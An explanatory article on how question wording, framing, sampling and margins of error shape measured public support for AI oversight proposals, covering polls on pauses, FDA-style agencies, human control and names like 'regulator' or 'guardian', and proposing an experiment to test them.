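# How Wording Changes Public Support for AI Control and Oversight Proposals

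## How question wording changes survey answers

Public support for controlling or overseeing artificial intelligence (AI) depends in part on how a survey describes the proposal. Researchers have polled the public about AI for more than a decade, and AI SHARE, a Purdue University database, holds about 1,800 questions from 218 studies. In *What Does the Public Think About AI?*, Dreksler, Law and colleagues (2025) warn that the results of such surveys depend heavily on framing, sampling and timing. In *Lack of replication or generalization?*, Silber, Tvinnereim and colleagues (2022) report that most of the evidence on how question design affects answers comes from American studies, many of them decades old.

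An oversight proposal is any plan to test, restrict, monitor, pause or shut down AI systems, or to hold their developers to rules. One example is a rule that powerful AI systems must pass a safety test before release. A pollster could ask, "Should the government allow companies to release powerful AI systems that have not passed a safety test?" or could replace "allow" with "forbid". Someone who answers "no" to the first version supports the same rule as someone who answers "yes" to the second. Suppose each version goes to a different group of respondents, and 66% say no to allowing while 60% say yes to forbidding. The gap might show that the word "forbid" discourages some people from supporting a rule they would otherwise accept. But it could also arise because some respondents pictured a different rule or had no firm view, or because chance put more supporters in one group than in the other.

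To test whether wording affects answers, researchers use survey experiments, in which they randomly give respondents different versions of a question or text. Krosnick (2010), in *Experiments for Evaluating Survey Questions*, writes that researchers have made such comparisons for a hundred years. Random assignment matters because two separate polls usually differ in more than wording, including the date, the sample and the preceding questions.

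Many of these experiments study framing, which takes two forms. Equivalence framing states the same facts in different words. Brugman (2025), in *Equivalence and emphasis frames*, gives the example of describing a policy as favoured by two-thirds of voters or opposed by one-third. Emphasis framing stresses different considerations about the same issue, such as AI's benefits or its dangers. According to Brugman, about nine in ten frames in political framing experiments are emphasis frames. These are closer to real political argument, but they also give people different information, so a shift in support may be a reasonable response to that information.

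### Two classic experiments

In a 1941 paper, Donald Rugg reported asking one group, "Do you think the United States should allow public speeches against democracy?" and asking a second group the same question with "forbid" in place of "allow". Klein, Ratliff and colleagues, in *Investigating Variation in Replicability*, report that 62% would not allow the speeches and 46% would forbid them. Frankovic, in *Forbid Or Allow?*, gives 75% and 54%. The figures would be consistent if about one respondent in six had no opinion and Frankovic left those respondents out of the percentages. Both sets of figures suggest that a large group would not allow the speeches but would not forbid them either.

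Klein and colleagues repeated the experiment in 36 samples, 25 of them American, with 6,344 participants in all. The gap was statistically significant in the expected direction in 97% of the samples, and on a standardised scale it was about three times as large as Rugg's. However, Silber and colleagues call the samples haphazard, and the participants were not a cross-section of any country.

The size of the gap also depends heavily on the subject. In 1989, the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey, tried both verbs on two subjects. On marriages between black and white people, 19% wanted the law to forbid them and 32% did not want the law to allow them. On a speech by an admitted communist, 34% would forbid it and 35% would not allow it. Frankovic, who was director of surveys at CBS News, regards double-digit gaps as the exception. Rugg's 16-point gap is therefore not a reliable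 estimate for questions about AI.

The other classic comparison comes from the General Social Survey, which names a series of national problems and asks whether the country spends too much, too little or about the right amount on each. Smith reported in *That Which We Call Welfare by Any Other Name Would Smell Sweeter* that in 1985, 64.7% said the country spent too little on "assistance to the poor", while 19.3% said the same of "welfare". Across the surveys he compared, the gap averaged 39 points. The gap remained in 2014, when the figures were 62% and 19%, according to the polling centre AP-NORC (2020).

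In a more recent test, in June 2024, the polling company YouGov asked half of its respondents about "government welfare" and half about "government assistance", and found no significant difference. This did not exactly repeat the older experiment, since neither phrase mentioned the poor, and where the survey asked who got too much or too little, both versions named the same groups. The words "the poor" may have caused much of the earlier difference, although public feeling about the word "welfare" may also have softened.

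### Why a word can move an answer

Respondents sometimes take the two wordings to mean different things. Smith noted that 46% of Americans had a great deal of confidence in "colleges" but only 29% in "professors", and a person can reasonably trust an institution more than its staff. The same may be true of the spending question. Albertson and Jessee (2022), in *Moderator Placement in Survey Experiments*, cite an argument by Gregory Huber and Celia Paris that respondents see different policies behind "welfare" and "assistance to the poor". If that is right, part of the gap reflects different opinions about two sets of programmes, and it is weaker evidence for the power of a label than textbooks suggest.

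A word can also change which considerations come to mind. Rugg's explanation, quoted in Macmillan's *It Depends How You Ask*, was that "forbid" makes the threat to civil liberties "more apparent". Smith thought that "welfare" made people think of waste and bureaucracy, and he had some evidence. In most of the surveys he checked, people who thought their taxes were too high were more likely to oppose spending on welfare, but slightly less likely to oppose spending on the poor. The three studies in *Hate Welfare But Help the Poor* trace the gap to stereotypes: people hold welfare recipients more responsible for their own poverty than they hold the poor.

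Researchers dispute the role of race in this explanation. Smith found that racial attitudes predicted answers to both wordings about equally well, and concluded that race could not account for the gap. In a study of 1,590 online participants, Albertson and Jessee found that the word "welfare" raised opposition much more among people who scored high on a scale of racial resentment. The two studies used different measures and very different samples, nearly four decades apart, so their findings may not directly contradict each other.

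An experiment on the word "freedom" provides the clearest evidence that wording affects answers by reminding people of something. In 1974, 65.8% of Americans would let someone make a speech against religion, and 71.7% would when asked about allowing "the freedom to speak". Silber and colleagues repeated the test in 11 countries between 2013 and 2015, with 23,370 respondents from probability samples. The American effect had shrunk to 2.8 points. The phrase also raised support in Canada, Germany, the Netherlands and Taiwan, but had no significant effect in the other six countries. It worked where people attached more importance to freedom. In the countries where it worked, it influenced highly educated people less, perhaps because they had already thought of free speech without the prompt. A phrase that raises support for an AI rule in the United States may therefore have no effect in Denmark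 or France.

Finally, wording gives people a hint about who is speaking. Klein and colleagues showed participants the same quotation about rebellion, attributed to either George Washington or Osama bin Laden. Participants agreed with it more when it was attributed to Washington, and the difference was larger in the American samples. Most survey questions name no speaker, but people can often guess. Brugman notes that even logically equivalent phrases can reveal a speaker's position. For example, someone who mentions the two-thirds in favour is probably one of them. "AI safeguards" and "AI red tape" might refer to the same regulation, but most listeners could tell which phrase its supporters use and which its opponents use.

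Wording can change people's answers without changing their minds. Frankovic suggests that people without strong opinions tend to say no both to forbidding something and to allowing it, so the position they appear to hold depends on which question they are asked. Outside a survey, people also hear the other side, and competing frames can then cancel each other out.

### Other features of a survey that change answers

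Acquiescence is the tendency to agree with a statement regardless of its content. *What the public thinks about AI and the implications for governance* (Dreksler, Clare and colleagues, 2025) reports that 82% of American voters agreed in July 2023 that technology executives cannot be trusted to regulate the AI industry themselves. Acquiescence may account for some of that 82%. The review also cites an international survey from October 2022 in which 71% disagreed with the statement that AI regulation is not needed. Acquiescence would have lowered the 71%, so that figure is stronger evidence of support for regulation than the 82%.

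A forced choice makes respondents pick between two stated options, so it measures only which one they prefer. In the July 2023 poll, 41% of voters preferred international regulation of AI and 24% preferred national regulation, after hearing arguments for each. The 41% might not oppose a national law if international regulation were not an option.

Question order matters because an earlier question can set a standard that people then feel bound to apply. In a 1948 American survey, 37% of people said they would admit communist news reporters to the country when that question came first. The share was 73% among people who were first asked whether a communist country should admit American reporters. Order does not always matter this much. Albertson and Jessee asked their questions about race before the spending question for some people and after it for others, and the welfare effect hardly changed.

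The "don't know" option affects both the level of support and the gap between wordings. Rugg's gap is 16 points among all respondents and 21 points among those with an opinion. Many people will make up an opinion if they aren't offered a "don't know" option. When George Bishop of the University of Cincinnati asked about repealing a "1975 Public Affairs Act" that had never existed, about a third of respondents gave a view, compared with at most 10% when they could choose "no opinion". Questions about AI bills that hardly anyone has read are prone to the same problem.

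Opt-in panels consist of people who volunteered to take surveys, usually online and for small rewards. YouGov draws its samples from such a panel, then matches and weights them to resemble the population. A probability-based panel, such as the one AP-NORC uses, starts from a random selection of households. The difference matters most when estimating the level of support, because volunteers' views may differ from other people's. Comparisons between two wordings are more reliable, since people in an opt-in panel can still be randomly assigned to a wording, but the results show the effect only among people like those on the panel.

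### How large a gap has to be

Suppose that the poll on untested AI systems had 1,000 respondents, 500 for each version. Even if the verb made no difference at all, the two halves would rarely give identical percentages. The usual 95% margin for the difference between two independent groups is:

margin = 1.96 × √[ p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂ ]

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two shares and n₁ and n₂ the numbers of people in each group. With 60% and 66%:

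margin = 1.96 × √[ (0.60 × 0.40)/500 + (0.66 × 0.34)/500 ] = 1.96 × 0.0305 ≈ 0.060

The observed difference is 6 points and its margin of error is also about 6 points, so the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from almost nothing to about 12 points. This gap is barely detectable by the conventional standard. The pollster would need four times as many people, 2,000 for each version, to halve the margin.

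Real polls have somewhat larger margins of error than the simple formula gives, because pollsters count some respondents more than others, and uneven weights add noise. YouGov published a margin of 3.5 points on a single percentage for its 1,105 respondents in June 2024, where the formula gives 2.9. AP-NORC's *Many believe poverty and homelessness are increasing* (2025) has a margin of 4.0 points for 1,121 respondents, where the formula also gives 2.9. If the margin on our 6-point gap grew in the same proportions, it would be about 7 or 8 points, and the gap would no longer count as detectable.

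Testing many phrases can also produce false positives. If a campaign compares ten phrases with a standard version and none has any real effect, it still has roughly a 40% chance of finding at least one "significant" difference, assuming the comparisons are independent. A single winning phrase from a long list therefore needs a second test on new people.

### Word, proposal and alternative

People who say that "wording" changed a poll result may mean any of three changes, but only one of them, replacing one word with another, is strictly a change in wording.

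| What changes | First version | Second version |
|---|---|---|
| The word | Not allow the release of untested AI systems | Forbid the release of untested AI systems |
| The proposal | Require a safety test before release | Require a safety test and a federal licence before release |
| The alternative | Government sets the safety rules, or companies set their own | Government sets the safety rules, or independent experts set them |

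Two survey questions can get very different levels of support because they propose different policies. In a 1968 Gallup poll that Smith cites, 31.9% endorsed welfare payments of up to $3,200 for a family of four, while 77.2% wanted the government to guarantee enough work for a family's wage earner to earn up to that sum. The amount was the same, but only the second policy required a job, so the gap reflects a preference about policy rather than an effect of wording.

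A change to the alternative in a question is easier to miss, because the wording of the favoured option can stay the same. Pew Research Center warns in its guide to writing questions that the choice of options, and the description of each, can influence answers. The alternative matters a good deal in questions about AI. The review by Dreksler, Clare and colleagues cites a British survey from May 2023 in which only 18% had confidence that technology companies would develop AI responsibly, so government regulation will look popular beside self-regulation by those companies. Yet 68% of British adults had little or no confidence in the government's ability to regulate AI effectively, so government regulation might well be less popular than oversight by a panel of independent experts.

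It is not always clear whether a change in wording also changes the proposal, as the argument over "welfare" shows. Researchers can check by asking each group, after it has answered, what it thinks the proposal would do. If people who read "forbid" and people who read "not allow" describe the same rule, with the same penalties and exceptions, the verb alone explains the gap in their answers. If one group imagines prison sentences and the other a delayed product launch, they have judged different proposals. Both groups may also agree on what the rule does and be mistaken, so a wording can pass this check and still be inaccurate.

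## Experiments on the words control, guardian and regulator

Campaigners could describe an office that tests AI systems and blocks the dangerous ones as a way to keep AI under human "control", as an AI "guardian" or as an AI "regulator". No published experiment appears to have randomly assigned these three words to the same proposal, so nobody can say whether the choice of word affects support, or by how much. The closest evidence comes from experiments on names for the technology itself, and from surveys about human control and the institutions people trust with AI.

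### Names for the technology

Langer, Hunsicker and colleagues (2022), in *Look! It's a Computer Program! It's an Algorithm! It's AI!*, ran two experiments to test whether people judge the same software differently when it goes by different names, such as "algorithm", "computer program" or "artificial intelligence". They recruited paid participants online, more than three-quarters of them from the United Kingdom.

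In an experiment by Langer and colleagues, 397 people each saw one of ten terms for a system, with no other information about it, and rated the system on six qualities. The term explained 44% of the variation in how familiar the system seemed, 36% of the variation in how tangible it seemed, and between 11% and 18% for the other four qualities, which included whether humans could control the system. Participants rated a "computer", a "computer program" and a "robot" as more controllable than "artificial intelligence". People who hear "AI" might therefore see more need for oversight than people who hear "computer program", although Langer and colleagues did not ask about rules.

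These effects may have been large because participants had little other information about the system. When the same participants compared the system with a human at 13 tasks, such as predicting the weather or diagnosing mental illness, the term made no detectable difference. Langer and colleagues suggest that the comparison led people to think of every system as "not a human". But the experiment had only about 40 people per term, so it could easily have missed a difference of a quarter of a point on its five-point scale.

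In the other experiment, 622 people read about a decision affecting an employee. Some read that the employee had to check a particular machine part in a factory, and others that the employee received a performance rating after a review of calls with customers. The decision-maker was either "a manager" or a system with one of six names. Overall, participants considered decisions by an "algorithm" or a "sophisticated statistical model" fairer than decisions by "artificial intelligence". They also trusted those two, and a "robot", more than "artificial intelligence". The names made no difference to ratings on a longer scale of procedural justice, which covers matters such as bias.

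No name for the system got the best ratings in every task. "Sophisticated statistical model" got the highest ratings for fairness and trust when the system judged a worker's performance, but the lowest when it assigned work. If names for an overseer have similar effects, a word that raises support for a proposal about AI in hiring could lower support for one about AI in weapons.

Langer and colleagues partly repeated an earlier study by Min Kyung Lee, who had found no significant difference between people's trust in an "algorithm" and in a human manager to assign work. They got the same result with "robot" and "computer program", but with the other four names, people trusted the system less than the manager. They conclude that a researcher's choice of term can decide whether a finding appears to replicate. That may be so, but they did not reproduce Lee's result even with "algorithm", the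 word she had used, so differences between the samples, or chance, must explain part of the mismatch. Each combination of name and task had only about 45 people.

In a survey published in 2019, the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research group then based in Oxford, asked 2,000 American adults whether the technology should be governed, a question neither experiment included. Each person saw one of three statements, chosen at random (*Appendix B*). One read "AI is a technology that requires careful management", and the others made the same claim about robots, or about AI and robots together. Agreement was 84% for AI, 82% for robots and 82% for both. The term had no significant effect in GovAI's regression (p = 0.146; *Appendix C*).

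This is weak evidence that names don't matter. The gap between "AI" and "robots" has a margin of error of about 4 points, so the experiment could not rule out an advantage of up to 6 points for "AI". Agreement was already so high that a more appealing term had little room to raise it. Agreeing to "careful management" also commits people to very little, since the statement didn't say who would do the managing, what powers they would have or what it would cost.

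GovAI also found that different terms made people think of different technologies. It randomly divided respondents into four groups and asked each group which of ten technologies used AI, automation, machine learning or robotics, with one term per group. 40% of the AI group said that industrial robots used AI, while 65% of the automation group said that they used automation. For film and book recommendations, the figures were 28% and 45%. The term made a significant difference for nine of the ten technologies. People can therefore agree that a technology needs careful management while having quite different machines in mind, which can't be seen from the agreement figure alone.

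Both sets of experiments predate the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, after which hundreds of millions of people began to use a product they knew as AI. In GovAI's survey, only 36% thought that Google Search used AI. The gaps that Langer and colleagues found, and the lack of one in GovAI's results, may not hold today.

### What people may hear in each word

"Control" is the most ambiguous of the three words because it doesn't specify who controls what. "Human control of AI" means that people can correct or stop an AI system. "AI controls", like "gun controls" or "price controls", are state restrictions on what companies and individuals may do. Either kind of control can exist without the other. A company might be able to shut down its systems without any government supervision, and a government could license every AI developer in the country even if none of them knew how to stop a system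 that resisted shutdown.

People also use the word "control" to mean control over their own work. *Americans Want to Feel in Control of AI* (2026), a blog post from the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, describes the worry that workers will lose control of their careers and firms will lose control of their data. It reports that 86% of business owners and executives wanted their business to prioritize "full ownership and control" of its AI systems, data and models, but gives no sample size for that figure. An executive who values this kind of control could easily oppose government control, since an inspector with access to the firm's models would reduce the firm's control over them.

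Shi and DiFranzo (2026) argue in *Human Control Is the Anchor, Not the Answer* that even people who work with AI every day mean different things by human control. They compared two Reddit forums about AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little supervision. Members of r/openclaw run agents on their own computers, while members of r/moltbook discuss a social network where agents post and humans mostly watch. They found that control on r/openclaw meant permissions, limits on what an agent could do and ways to undo its mistakes. On r/moltbook, it had more to do with whether people should trust what an agent posts and who is responsible for it.

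Shi and DiFranzo's evidence that the two forums had different worries is stronger than their evidence that members used the word "control" in different senses. Software sorted 698 discussion threads into three topics according to which words tended to occur together, and a single analyst then assigned each topic to a theme. The theme "human control/oversight" covered 55% of the discussion on r/openclaw and 20% on r/moltbook, but neither "control" nor "oversight" appears among the ten leading words listed for any topic. The study also covers only about a week of activity by enthusiasts, whose concerns may not be typical of the public's.

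"Regulator" conveys more about powers than "control" or "guardian" does. Most people will picture a public body that can set binding rules and penalise companies that break them. The word does not specify whether that body could block a product in advance or only impose a fine afterwards, or whether it would be state, federal or international. Some industries fund and run their own regulators, so the body might not be public. The word also brings regulation to mind, which could reduce support among conservatives, who disliked the phrase "more regulation" in message tests.

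Americans do not seem to reject regulators as such. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, asked adults who should determine how such systems develop. In its *FLI Advanced AI Survey Analysis* (2025), "national government regulatory agencies" ranked in the top three, alongside international and independent scientific organisations, and technology companies came fourth. This ranking compares regulatory agencies with other bodies, but does not show whether the agencies would have ranked higher or lower under another name.

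"Guardian" suggests someone who protects vulnerable people and acts in their interest. It describes how an office is expected to behave, not what the office is allowed to do. A government could use the name for a body with sweeping powers or for one that only publishes advice. In law, a guardian also makes decisions for a child, or for an adult who cannot make them alone, so some people may find the word patronising.

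The phrase "AI guardian" is also ambiguous, because it could mean either an office that protects people from AI or an AI system that protects people. Someone who favours human control might be appalled by the second idea, while someone who trusts machines more than politicians might prefer it. "AI regulator" is ambiguous in the same way, but people already know regulators as human institutions, so fewer are likely to picture a machine. An experiment could measure how many people misread each phrase.

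| Word | Likely first impression | What it leaves open | Possible misreading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | Someone can direct or stop AI | Whether people control machines or the state controls firms | Each person keeps control of their own AI tools |
| Regulator | A public body with legal powers | Which powers, and at what level of government | An industry body that sets its own rules |
| Guardian | A benevolent protector | Whether it has any powers | An AI system that watches over people |

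A survey that swapped these words without describing the office would therefore test several proposals at once. If "guardian" got the most support, that might be because people like the word, because they prefer an adviser to an enforcer, or because some of them want a machine in charge.

### Surveys on keeping AI under control

The highest figures for "control" come from the AI Policy Institute, a research and polling group that wrote and ran its own survey in June 2026. As AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) explains, the respondents were 1,007 likely voters from opt-in panels, and the margin of error was 4.2 points. Three items asked whether people agreed or disagreed with a statement. The wording and results appear in AI Policy Institute's *AI Toplines* (2026):

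- 84% agreed, and 7% disagreed, that "there is a serious risk of losing control of these systems" as they grow more powerful and that Congress should see to it.
- 82% agreed, and 8% disagreed, that companies "should not build AI systems smarter than humans" before showing that "they can control them".
- 86% agreed, and 6% disagreed, that there should be "a guaranteed 'off switch'" for the most powerful systems, though the statement did not specify a mechanism.

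All three statements favour control, so acquiescence, the habit of agreeing with statements, would raise every figure. The institute could have measured this effect by giving half the sample a reversed statement, for example that companies should be free to build such systems before they can show control. Without that comparison, nobody can tell how much of the 82% to 86% reflects acquiescence. Most people also chose oversight in the survey's forced choices, where they could not simply agree, but the majorities were smaller, at 62% to 78%, and the proposals were different.

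The statement about Congress is also flawed because it joins two claims. A voter might think the risk is serious but want the courts or the companies to deal with it. Another might doubt the risk but see no harm in Congress looking into it. Neither can answer accurately, and the 84% may include some of both.

These results suggest that people respond favourably when "control" means people controlling machines. The demand that companies prove they can control their systems had the support of 84% of Democrats and 83% of Republicans. In practice, someone would have to judge the proof and stop companies that fail, but the statement did not specify who. The results cannot show whether the word "control" is itself persuasive, because the statement with the highest agreement left it out but also made a different demand.

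An AP-NORC survey with a better sample had similar results. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that the survey covered 2,140 American adults from a probability-based panel in late September 2026, with a margin of error of 2.9 points. About eight in ten thought it extremely or very important for the government to ensure that AI stays under human control, according to the Associated Press story in Fortune, *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026). The shares of Democrats and Republicans were similar.

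A habit of agreeing with statements is less of a concern here because respondents were rating importance. They also distinguished between worthy goals, although it is easy to call all of them important. Only about half gave the same rating to promoting innovation, and slightly fewer gave it to competing with China. About as many gave it to protecting workers as to human control.

The AP-NORC item combines two senses of "control", since the government would act and humans would control the machines. It doesn't specify what the government would do, so people who want very different policies could all have said "extremely important". Respondents also had little confidence in the politicians who would choose the policy. 31% approved of President Trump's handling of AI, and 39% trusted neither party to handle it well. A phrase like "human control" may be popular partly because people can support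 the goal without deciding whom to trust with it.

People may rate human control highly even if it isn't their main concern about AI. When pollsters asked voters whether economic disruption or AI falling out of human control worried them more, voters leaned towards economic disruption, according to the Foundation for American Innovation.

### Surveys on who should be in charge

Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle (2026), of the American research organisation RAND, asked the public directly whom it would trust. For *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed*, they surveyed 2,000 American adults in March and April 2025 and weighted the results to match the population. They first asked how important it was that the most capable AI systems "be monitored for safety and overseen by a responsible entity", giving the US government and non-profit organisations as examples. On a ten-point scale, 78% answered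 six or higher and 48% gave the maximum.

"Responsible entity" has much the same weakness as "guardian". It implies that the overseer will behave well but doesn't describe its powers. Few people would object to oversight by someone responsible, so the 78% may overstate support for any particular overseer.

Sargent and colleagues then asked, "who would you trust most to manage and operate them?" The choices were the US government, a foreign government, private firms, a public-private partnership, a multinational partnership, no oversight, or none of the above. The most common answer was "none of the above". Among people who chose one of the substantive options, more than half picked one of the two partnerships. Private firms and the US government received moderate support.

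Sargent and colleagues treat "none of the above" as a sign that people had no opinion. But some may have firmly believed that none of these bodies deserved trust, which would fit the low confidence in both parties that AP-NORC found. The difference matters to anyone who wants to build support, because people with no opinion might respond to a good description of a new office, whereas people who distrust every institution might not believe it.

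The question also asked who should "manage and operate" AI systems, which is a different job from overseeing them. A respondent who wanted private firms to run AI systems under a strict federal regulator would have had to answer "private firms". The survey is therefore an uncertain guide to whom Americans would trust as an overseer, although people who cared more about monitoring did answer differently. Each extra point of importance they gave monitoring on the ten-point scale raised the odds of choosing a multinational partnership over "none of the above" by about 23%, raised the odds of choosing the US government by about 12%, and lowered the odds of choosing private firms.

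The friendly word "partnership" may have raised support for the options that contained it. A "multinational partnership" would presumably include foreign governments, and few people are likely to choose an option labeled "foreign governments". But a partnership also differs in substance from a single government, because several members must agree and can check one another. The survey cannot show how much of the support came from the word and how much from the arrangement.

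In a larger experiment, reported in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States in December 2025. Each person chose one proposal for regulating AI from each of nine pairs, with three pairs each on the workplace, policing and warfare. The proposals varied at random in their aim (people's safety or technological innovation), in who would develop the rules ("government authorities" or "technology firms") and in whether the rules would be national or international. This design, called a conjoint experiment, shows how much each feature matters to respondents.

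A proposal's aim affected people's choices most. They chose proposals with a safety aim 12 percentage points more often than those with an innovation aim. The gap between government authorities and technology firms was roughly 3 points.

That figure understates the preference somewhat. In about 43% of pairs, both proposals had the same author, so the author could not affect the choice and government-written proposals won half the time by definition. A gap of 3 points means that government-written proposals won about 51.5% of the time overall. If g is their share of wins against proposals by technology firms, then:

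0.43 × 50% + 0.57 × g ≈ 51.5%

This gives g ≈ 52.6%, so government authorities beat technology firms by about 53 to 47 when the two competed directly. The same calculation for the aim gives safety a win of about 60 to 40.

The preference for government also varied by country and subject. Respondents in China, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States favoured government authorities. Brazilians slightly favoured technology firms, and people in India and South Africa had no significant preference. Across all seven countries, people had no clear preference about who should write the rules for AI in the workplace. The effect of an overseer's name could easily vary in the same way, since "government regulator" will sound better where people think well of the government.

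Neither study tested the effect of a name, so these results don't show which name to choose. RAND's respondents chose between different organisations, and the conjoint experiment compared rules written by government authorities with rules written by the companies themselves, which are different policies. The effect of a name could be smaller or larger than the 3-point gap, or in the opposite direction. To measure it, researchers would have to change only the name and keep the institution and its powers the same.

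### One office, three names

Such an experiment would be simple to run. Researchers would give every respondent the same description of a proposed office and insert one of three names at random. For example:

> Congress is considering a new federal office called [AI Control / the AI Guardian / the AI Regulator]. Its human inspectors would test the most powerful AI systems before release. The office could block any system that failed, and it could fine companies that released it anyway. Companies would pay for the tests, which could delay new products by several months.

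Respondents would say whether they supported the office, opposed it or were not sure. They would then answer a short comprehension check on whether people or an AI system would carry out the tests, whether the office could block a release or only advise against it, which systems it would cover, and who would pay. The check should come after the question about support because it might otherwise draw attention to powers or costs that people would have overlooked.

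The researchers should keep everyone in the main analysis, including people who fail the check. If "guardian" leads many respondents to picture an AI system, dropping those people would hide one of the word's main effects, and the three groups would no longer be comparable. Langer and colleagues removed participants who could not recall which term they had seen. That suits a study of how people react to a word they have noticed, but is less suitable for predicting how a whole population would respond.

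As with "forbid" and "not allow", a gap in support could be attributed to the name only if the groups understood the office in the same way. The most worrying result would be if "guardian" raised support by several points but also produced the most wrong answers about who runs the tests. If neither support nor comprehension differed, campaigners could choose the name that best describes the office.

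The sample would have to be larger than in most polls. A survey of 1,007 people, the size of the AI Policy Institute's, would leave about 336 for each name and a margin of error of roughly 7 points on the difference between two names. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference between p₁ and p₂, researchers need about this many people per name:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [ p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂) ] / (p₁ − p₂)²

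Detecting a difference between 65% support under one name and 70% under another requires about 1,400 people per name. With three names there are three comparisons, and a stricter threshold to guard against false positives would raise the requirement to about 1,800 people per name, or about 5,500 in total, before adjusting for uneven weights.

The experiment would benefit from a second set of groups who saw only the name of the office and a one-line statement that it would oversee AI, because most people will see a real proposal in a headline and never read the description. Langer and colleagues found that the word had its largest effects when people knew nothing else about the system, so the three names might produce a wide gap in the short version and a narrow one in the full version. In that case, much of the gap would come from people filling in missing details, and describing the office's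 powers would remove that part.

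## Polls on pausing, banning or setting standards for AI

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking researchers to pause work on certain large AI systems for at least six months. More than 1,000 technology leaders signed it, and pollsters soon asked Americans whether they agreed. One of those polls randomly assigned respondents different wordings, which is rare in research on oversight proposals. The results are too old to show what Americans think now, but they show how easily people can mistake other differences between polls for an effect of wording.

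### A six-month pause

In April 2023, YouGov randomly gave 1,000 adult citizens one of three versions of a question. The shortest asked only whether they would "support or oppose a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development". The second began by describing the letter and its warning of "profound risks to society and humanity". The third added critics' argument that the letter overstated the risks and threatened research that has large social and economic benefits.

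| Version | Support | Oppose |
|---|---|---|
| Question alone | 57% | 22% |
| With the letter's argument | 61% | 19% |
| With the letter's argument and the critics' reply | 60% | 20% |

YouGov concluded that wording seemed to have little effect. But with about 333 people per version, the margin of error on the difference between two versions was about 7.5 points, even before adjusting for weighting. The letter's argument could have raised support by as much as 11 points, or lowered it slightly. The critics' reply could have lowered support for a pause by 8 points. The test rules out a very large effect from these particular sentences, but not a moderate one.

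A larger gap appeared between two groups who read the same words. YouGov (2023) asked 20,810 adults the second version on 3 April, and 69% supported a pause, compared with 61% in the test a few days later. The margin of error on that 8-point difference is about 5 points, so chance is unlikely to explain it. The later sample was also no less worried about AI in general, since 46% of people in each poll were at least somewhat concerned that it would end the human race.

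Question order may explain the difference. The later poll asked about nine possible causes of human extinction before it asked about the pause, and AI may have seemed less urgent beside nuclear weapons and world war. The letter may also have faded from the news in the few days between the polls.

Elsey and Moss (2023), in *US public opinion of AI policy and risk*, found less support still, with 51% in favour of a pause and 25% against. Their think tank, Rethink Priorities, surveyed 2,444 adults on 14 April. The question referred to "some" technology leaders instead of more than 1,000, and added that others disagreed. Elsey and Moss suggest that this more neutral wording may explain the lower support.

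Mentioning disagreement among technology leaders may have lowered support in the Rethink Priorities poll, but YouGov's third version also gave the critics' side and still got 60%. Perhaps respondents took disagreement among technology leaders more seriously than criticism from unnamed people. The samples also differed, as Rethink Priorities recruited people through Prolific, which pays people to take part in studies, and used a statistical model to adjust the results to the population. Rethink Priorities also offered a neutral answer, but that can explain little of the gap, because 24% of its respondents took no side, compared with about 20% of those who saw YouGov's third version.

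### An agency like the FDA

A poll's date and method can greatly affect measured support even when the wording barely changes. In January 2023, Monmouth University asked Americans about a federal agency that would regulate AI much as the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medicines and medical devices. According to Elsey and Moss, 55% were in favour and 41% against. When Rethink Priorities asked a very similar question in April, 70% were in favour and 21% against.

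That 15-point rise is far larger than any difference in YouGov's wording test, and too large to be due to chance. OpenAI released GPT-4 and the open letter appeared between the two polls, so opinion may really have changed. The two organisations may also have reached different kinds of people. Fear of AI can't be the whole explanation, since Monmouth's respondents were much gloomier about the technology yet less supportive of an agency. A campaign that had adopted a new slogan in February could easily have credited the slogan with all 15 points.

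*No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) gives a starker example of how sampling can change a poll's results. In one opt-in poll, 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust is a myth. When Pew Research Center asked its probability-based panel the same question, 3% agreed. Most questions about AI are less likely to attract joke answers, but the example is a reason for caution about exact levels of support in any opt-in poll.

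Elsey and Moss also found that Democrats were more likely than Republicans to support the agency, while party made no clear difference to support for the pause. They suggest that people may have pictured researchers or companies pausing voluntarily, without government involvement. YouGov's questions did not specify who would enforce a pause, so supporters may have included people who would reject a legally binding one.

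### Eight questions about oversight

The AI Policy Institute's June 2026 survey included eight questions about federal oversight as well as the three statements on control. The institute reports that support ranged from 59% to 78% "depending on how the question is framed".

| Oversight option | Alternative | For oversight | Against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory safety and security standards | No regulation | 78% | 8% |
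| Law requiring safety tests before release | Oppose the bill | 71% | 13% |
| Focus on safety review | Focus on AI opportunity | 69% | 19% |
| Formal review, similar to that for new drugs | Light-touch oversight | 68% | 20% |
| Required government review | Voluntary review | 65% | 22% |
| Formal review before release | Oppose it | 65% | 19% |
| Government-led standards | Company-led standards | 62% | 24% |
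| National-security testing by government experts | Oppose it | 59% | 23% |

The AI Policy Institute's methodology section mentions "split-sample experiments", which would mean that different people saw different versions of the questions, but the published results show no sign of a split. Where a question went to only some respondents, the institute gives their number, such as the 305 people it asked which party they leaned towards. It gives no such number for any of the policy questions, so all 1,007 people probably answered all eight questions.

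If so, differences between the samples cannot explain the gaps, because the same people gave every answer. But someone who has just endorsed government testing may feel obliged to endorse required review two questions later, which would make support look steadier than it is.

Most of the questions also differ in what they propose. In the question that got 59% support, government experts would test AI models through arrangements with the companies. In the one that got 71%, a law would require the companies to do the testing. Both questions gave arguments for and against, and in both the critics warned of government influence and slower progress. A voter who distrusts federal officials could support the law but oppose government testing. The 12-point gap may therefore reflect a preference about who does the testing, and is weak evidence for the effect of any particular phrase.

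Support varied much less across the questions that proposed roughly the same thing. Four of the eight asked about government review of the most advanced models before release. One attributed the idea to White House officials, another contrasted required review with voluntary review, a third compared it to the review of new drugs, and the fourth contrasted it with a focus on helping American companies develop AI quickly. Support was 65%, 65%, 68% and 69%. These questions still differ in details, and respondents may have tried to be consistent, but a 4-point range is small given how differently the idea was presented. Much of the 19-point range across all eight questions probably comes from differences between the proposals.

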